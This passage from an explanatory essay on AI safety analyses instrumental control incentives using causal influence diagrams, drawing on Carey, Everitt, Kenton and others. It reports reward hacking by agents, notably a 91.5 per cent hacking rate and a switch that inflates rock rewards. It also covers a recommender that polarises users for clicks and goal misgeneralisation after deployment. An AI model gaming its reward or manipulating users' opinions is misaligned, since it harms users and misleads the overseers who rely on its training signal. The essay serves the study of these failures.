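A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), shows how much depends on the overseer by replacing the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from a trained classifier. In the original work's released data, agents given ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases, while agents trained with MONA never did and completed the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath also observed no hacking with the best learned overseer, but that agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with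 about a million in the original, and an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack. Heath interprets the result as a sign of too little training. The experiment tests whether an agent can learn anything useful from imperfect approval, and provides little evidence about whether the incentive is gone.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a method closer to the fixed baseline. The agent first learns to estimate how good a course of action is, using examples that contain no reward hacking. When it later receives a surprising reward, it simulates two short training runs, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimate, held frozen, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

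One test environment has diamonds worth 1 point per step, rocks worth −1, and a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks to +10. An ordinary agent uses the switch and collects rocks. The new agent's estimate still favours diamonds, so it rejects the experiences that would teach it to prefer rocks. Across four grid environments and three simulated robots, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

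The link to instrumental control incentives is indirect. The frozen estimate resembles current-reward-function optimisation, because a change in the reward can't raise the score of the behaviour that caused it. But the method filters what the agent learns from and doesn't change the reward. The estimate also keeps changing as the agent accepts new experiences, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimate stays. In an environment where a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, the method worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

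## How the verdict depends on the model drawn

Applying the definition requires a diagram of the system, and two people can draw different diagrams of the same system without either getting a fact wrong. Carey credits an example of this to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

### One learner, two diagrams

Christiano's example uses Q-learning, a common way to train an agent by trial and error. The agent estimates the reward that each action brings in each state, and it picks the action with the highest estimate, called a Q-value. When the agent sees a state s and takes an action d, the action affects the next state, and the reward R depends on that state.

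It is natural to draw the reward as the utility. A path then leads from the action through the next state to the reward, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But the part of the program that picks the action never handles the reward. It only looks up

q(s, d) = E[R | s, d]

and takes the d that makes this largest. Suppose we draw that part as the agent and q as its utility. The utility now depends only on s and d, and no path leads to it from the next state. There can be no incentive on the next state, and any change to it is a side effect.

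We can analyze the recommender with both diagrams. Suppose that during training it tried both kinds of post on many users and stored the average clicks for each. It now shows the kind with the higher average.

| What we draw as the utility | Apolitical posts | Political posts | Choice | Political posts, but opinion responds to apolitical ones | Instrumental control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
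| Clicks | 3.8 | 5.2 | Political | 2.8 | Yes |
| Stored estimate of clicks | 3.8 | 5.2 | Political | 5.2 | No |

Both rows describe the same program polarising the same users. Carey warns that, under the second diagram, a harmful influence may still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

Training produced the stored 5.2 by counting clicks. If political posts had polarised no more people than apolitical ones do, training would have stored 2.8 instead, and the program would now show apolitical posts. The second diagram begins after training has ended, so it leaves out the step in which opinions shaped the choice. With a true side effect there is no such step. For example, if expected clicks were 3 + D, training would store 3 and 4 whatever the posts did to anyone's opinions.

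Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find a similar ambiguity in the redesigned recommender, whose reward is predicted clicks. The redesign seems safe because its diagram has no arrow from changed opinions to predicted clicks. But if the site fitted its prediction model to ordinary click logs, as sites commonly do, the predictions would be 3.8 and 5.2, and the program would go on polarising people. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably meant a model that predicts clicks from users' original opinions, but both kinds of model have the same diagram.

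### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues' remedy is to identify the decision and utility variables by experiment instead of by assumption. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

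The simplest example agent is a mouse on an icy floor. It starts in the middle of three squares and sets off left or right. It gets where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Setting off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off to the left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice made the mouse slip three times in four, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew about the ice would set off to the left.

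To capture this, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a mechanism, a second variable that fixes how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's decision is its policy, and the mechanism of its position is the slipperiness of the ice. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if that other one responds. Repeat for every pair.
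2. For each arrow, from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, check whether the response survives when W no longer affects anything else. Check also that it stops when V no longer affects anything.
3. If both are true, mark W as a utility and V as a decision.

The mouse's policy responds to the ice, but it would stop doing so if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, so position is only a means. The policy would still respond to where the cheese is even if getting the cheese had no further effect, so getting the cheese is the utility.

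By this standard a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process as the agent for most trained policies, since a policy can't adapt once training has ended. For the recommender, this favours the diagram with clicks as the utility, because retraining in a world where posts affected opinions differently would change the stored numbers.

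Kenton and colleagues also work through an actor-critic system, which is closely related to Christiano's example. A critic rates each action by its expected reward, and an actor picks the action with the highest rating. The procedure finds two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of its action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that rating. A single-agent definition doesn't apply to this diagram, and Carey notes that adding the critic as a second decision-maker wouldn't change which variables pass the graphical test. Yet the actor and critic together steer the state towards reward. Kenton and colleagues recover the expected incentive by drawing a coarser diagram, with one agent in place of the separate actor and critic. They say that a concept for several agents should capture the joint influence of actor and critic, but they don't define one.

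For the redesigned recommender, the procedure distinguishes the two prediction models. If the site fits the model to click logs, a change in how users' opinions respond to posts changes the predictions, so there is an arrow between those two mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can trust an ordinary diagram only when no mechanism except a policy responds to another.

The proof that the procedure finds the right diagram assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. An experimenter may be able to do this in a simulation, but nobody can choose how real people's opinions respond to what they read.

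The procedure in *Discovering Agents* also needs someone to choose the variables first. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent in a model that includes mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them. In a forum post also titled *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton (2022) accepts that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on the overall choice of variables. Commenting under the post, Carey doubts that there is an objectively right way to decide what counts as a policy, and asks whether a spinal reflex would count as one. Everitt replies that evolution made the decision behind a reflex, and that in a game played many times, the variables of the game itself determine the division into variables and mechanisms. That answer suits a recommender, which serves many users, better than a system that acts once. The later *Discovering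 Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton et al., 2024) says that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Arrows that fit the data but are not causes

Both diagrams of the Q-learner are accurate as far as they go. Sometimes only one diagram is accurate, although both fit everything the agent could do. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two influence diagrams of one decision problem, one with an arrow from X to the utility and one without it. The lamp from the discussion of value of control shows how this can happen. D is the switch, X is the lamp and U is whether the room is lit:

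First diagram: X = D, U = X

Second diagram: X = D, U = D

Under any policy for the switch, the two models give the same probabilities for all three variables. The second diagram also meets the weaker standard of causality that Shachter and Heckerman used, because everything that responds to the switch is downstream of it. Someone who only wants to know which way to flip the switch can use either.

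If the switch is on but the lamp alone responds as though it were off, the room goes dark in the first model and stays lit in the second. Only the first model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the lamp. The first model is correct because the light comes from the lamp. Unscrewing the bulb with the switch on would confirm this, but data from only flipping the switch can't show which model is right.

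In another pair of diagrams, Everitt and colleagues reverse an arrow between two variables that come before the decision. The new diagram still fits the data, but one of the variables can no longer have value of control or a response incentive. Drawing such an arrow backwards can't create or remove an instrumental control incentive on either variable, because the decision affects neither of them.

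### The world and the agent's beliefs

So far the model has described the world, and the agent has chosen the best policy for that world. A real agent chooses based on what it has learned, which may be wrong. Carey therefore evaluates intention in a model of the agent's beliefs, but the incentive in a model of reality. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* likewise uses separate causal models for the environment and the agent's representation of it.

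The next table gives two ways a recommender could be mistaken. In both cases, political posts polarise users, as before, and the recommender shows them.

| Real expected clicks | Expected clicks in the program's own model | Incentive on opinion in the world | Incentive on opinion in the program's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − D | 3 + 4O − D | No | Yes |
| 3 + 4O − D | 3 + D | Yes | No |

In the upper row, opinions have no effect on clicks, but the program's model includes such an effect. The program polarises users to gain clicks but instead loses one click per user. An auditor who looked only at the world would find no incentive on opinion and would expect the program to show apolitical posts.

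In the lower row, the program's model attributes the extra clicks to users simply liking political posts. The program therefore doesn't show the posts because they polarise users, even though polarisation causes the extra clicks. Further training would still reinforce showing the posts, because the clicks are real. The world model is therefore more useful for predicting what training will favour, while the belief model better explains why a finished program acts as it does.

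The two models may agree for very capable agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a result by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that an agent able to find the best policy under every change to its environment must have learned how that environment works. No existing system adapts that well. The paper also assumes that the agent's model has the same variables as the model of the world, but a recommender's model might have no variable for a user's political opinion.

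Among newer frameworks, Benthall and Lujan's 2026 framework bears most directly on this problem. It doesn't assume that agents form beliefs rationally, and a modeller can draw how an agent's memory forms as part of the causal process.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock that opens with the code 9, 9. The agent sets the first digit and then the second, and it gets 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

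If the agent has set the first digit to 9, its best second choice is 9, which opens the lock. If the second dial alone responded as though the agent had chosen 5, the lock would stay shut and the utility would fall from 1 to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If the agent has set the first digit to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows, so the agent has no such incentive.

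Carey's general method is to pick one decision, fix the policy at all the others, and apply the single-decision definition to what remains. The answer may vary with the policy that the analyst fixes, which gives four variants:

- **A-pre-optimal:** the incentive is present for all policies.
- **A-optimal:** it is present for all optimal policies.
- **E-optimal:** it is present for at least one optimal policy.
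- **E-pre-optimal:** it is present for at least one policy of any kind.

Each variant implies the one below it. What holds for all policies holds for all optimal policies, what holds for all optimal policies holds for at least one, and what holds for at least one optimal policy holds for at least one policy. None of the reverse implications holds. In the table below, the first and second switches are each 0 or 1, except in the lock.

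| Utility | Best first choice | First choices that give the second an incentive | Strongest variant that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First switch plus second switch | 1 | 0 and 1 | A-pre-optimal |
| 1 if both digits are 9 | 9 | 9 | A-optimal |
| 1 if either switch is on | 0 or 1 | 0 | E-optimal |
| 2 if the first switch is on, otherwise the second switch | 1 | 0 | E-pre-optimal |

In the third row, an agent can do as well as possible either by leaving the first switch off and relying on the second, or by turning the first on and ignoring the second. In the fourth row, the second switch is useful only to an agent that has already made a mistake.

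The optimal variants suit a fully trained agent, and the other two cover agents that are still learning. An agent that always starts with 8 gains nothing from the second digit. An agent that picks its first digit at random opens the lock one time in ten if its second digit is 9, so it has an incentive on the second dial.

The graphical test still works with several decisions. To test one decision, the analyst redraws the others as ordinary variables and looks for a path from that decision through X to a utility. Carey shows that if there is no such path, none of the four variants can hold.

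### When training falls short or goes astray

The definition covers only optimal policies, and a trained system may fall short of them. It may never have learned that polarised users click more, so the incentive exists but the system doesn't act on it. Or it may have learned to polarise people even though this doesn't improve its score.

A very capable system can also pursue something other than its training objective. Suppose engineers train the redesigned recommender, which they reward for clicks under users' original opinions, on people whose opinions are already fixed. One in five is polarised, whatever posts they see. Actual clicks then equal clicks under original opinions, at 3.8 for apolitical posts and 2.8 for political ones, so a program that pursues actual clicks will behave perfectly throughout training. The site then releases it to the more impressionable users of the running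 example.

| Goal the program has learned | Apolitical posts | Political posts | Choice after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks under original opinions | 3.8 | 2.8 | Apolitical |
| Actual clicks | 3.8 | 5.2 | Political |

The engineers' diagram, with their own objective as the utility, has no incentive on opinion, but the program in the lower row does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls such a training environment ambiguous between two goals. It proves that if a training method might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, and a second goal fits the training environment but diverges badly from the intended goal elsewhere, then the method may produce an agent that pursues the second goal in new situations. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, and real training methods may favour some goals over others. The CoinRun agents that ran past the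 coin to the end of the level suggest that the problem can occur in practice.

### Other agents in the environment

The definition divides the world into one agent and its environment, and assumes that the environment's functions stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Carey points out that this can produce both false positives and false negatives when part of the environment is another agent.

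A single-agent diagram permits any function for how a rival responds, including ones that no sensible rival would follow. Some of the incentives it allows may be impossible if the analyst assumes that the rival also plays its best strategy.

A model can also leave out some of the agent's influence, because other agents may respond to its policy as well as to its particular decisions. Suppose writers submit articles to a site before a recommender chooses which to show. Because the articles come first, no arrow leads to them from the recommender's choice, and the graphical test rules out an incentive on them. But writers learn what the recommender tends to promote and write accordingly, so a policy of promoting angry articles will bring in more of them. If angry articles get more clicks, the recommender benefits from this influence, although no path in the diagram represents it.

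Hammond and colleagues' framework for causal games can represent several agents, but Carey considers it groundwork and leaves a full analysis of the agents' incentives to later research. Benthall and Lujan's 2026 framework covers only one agent for now.
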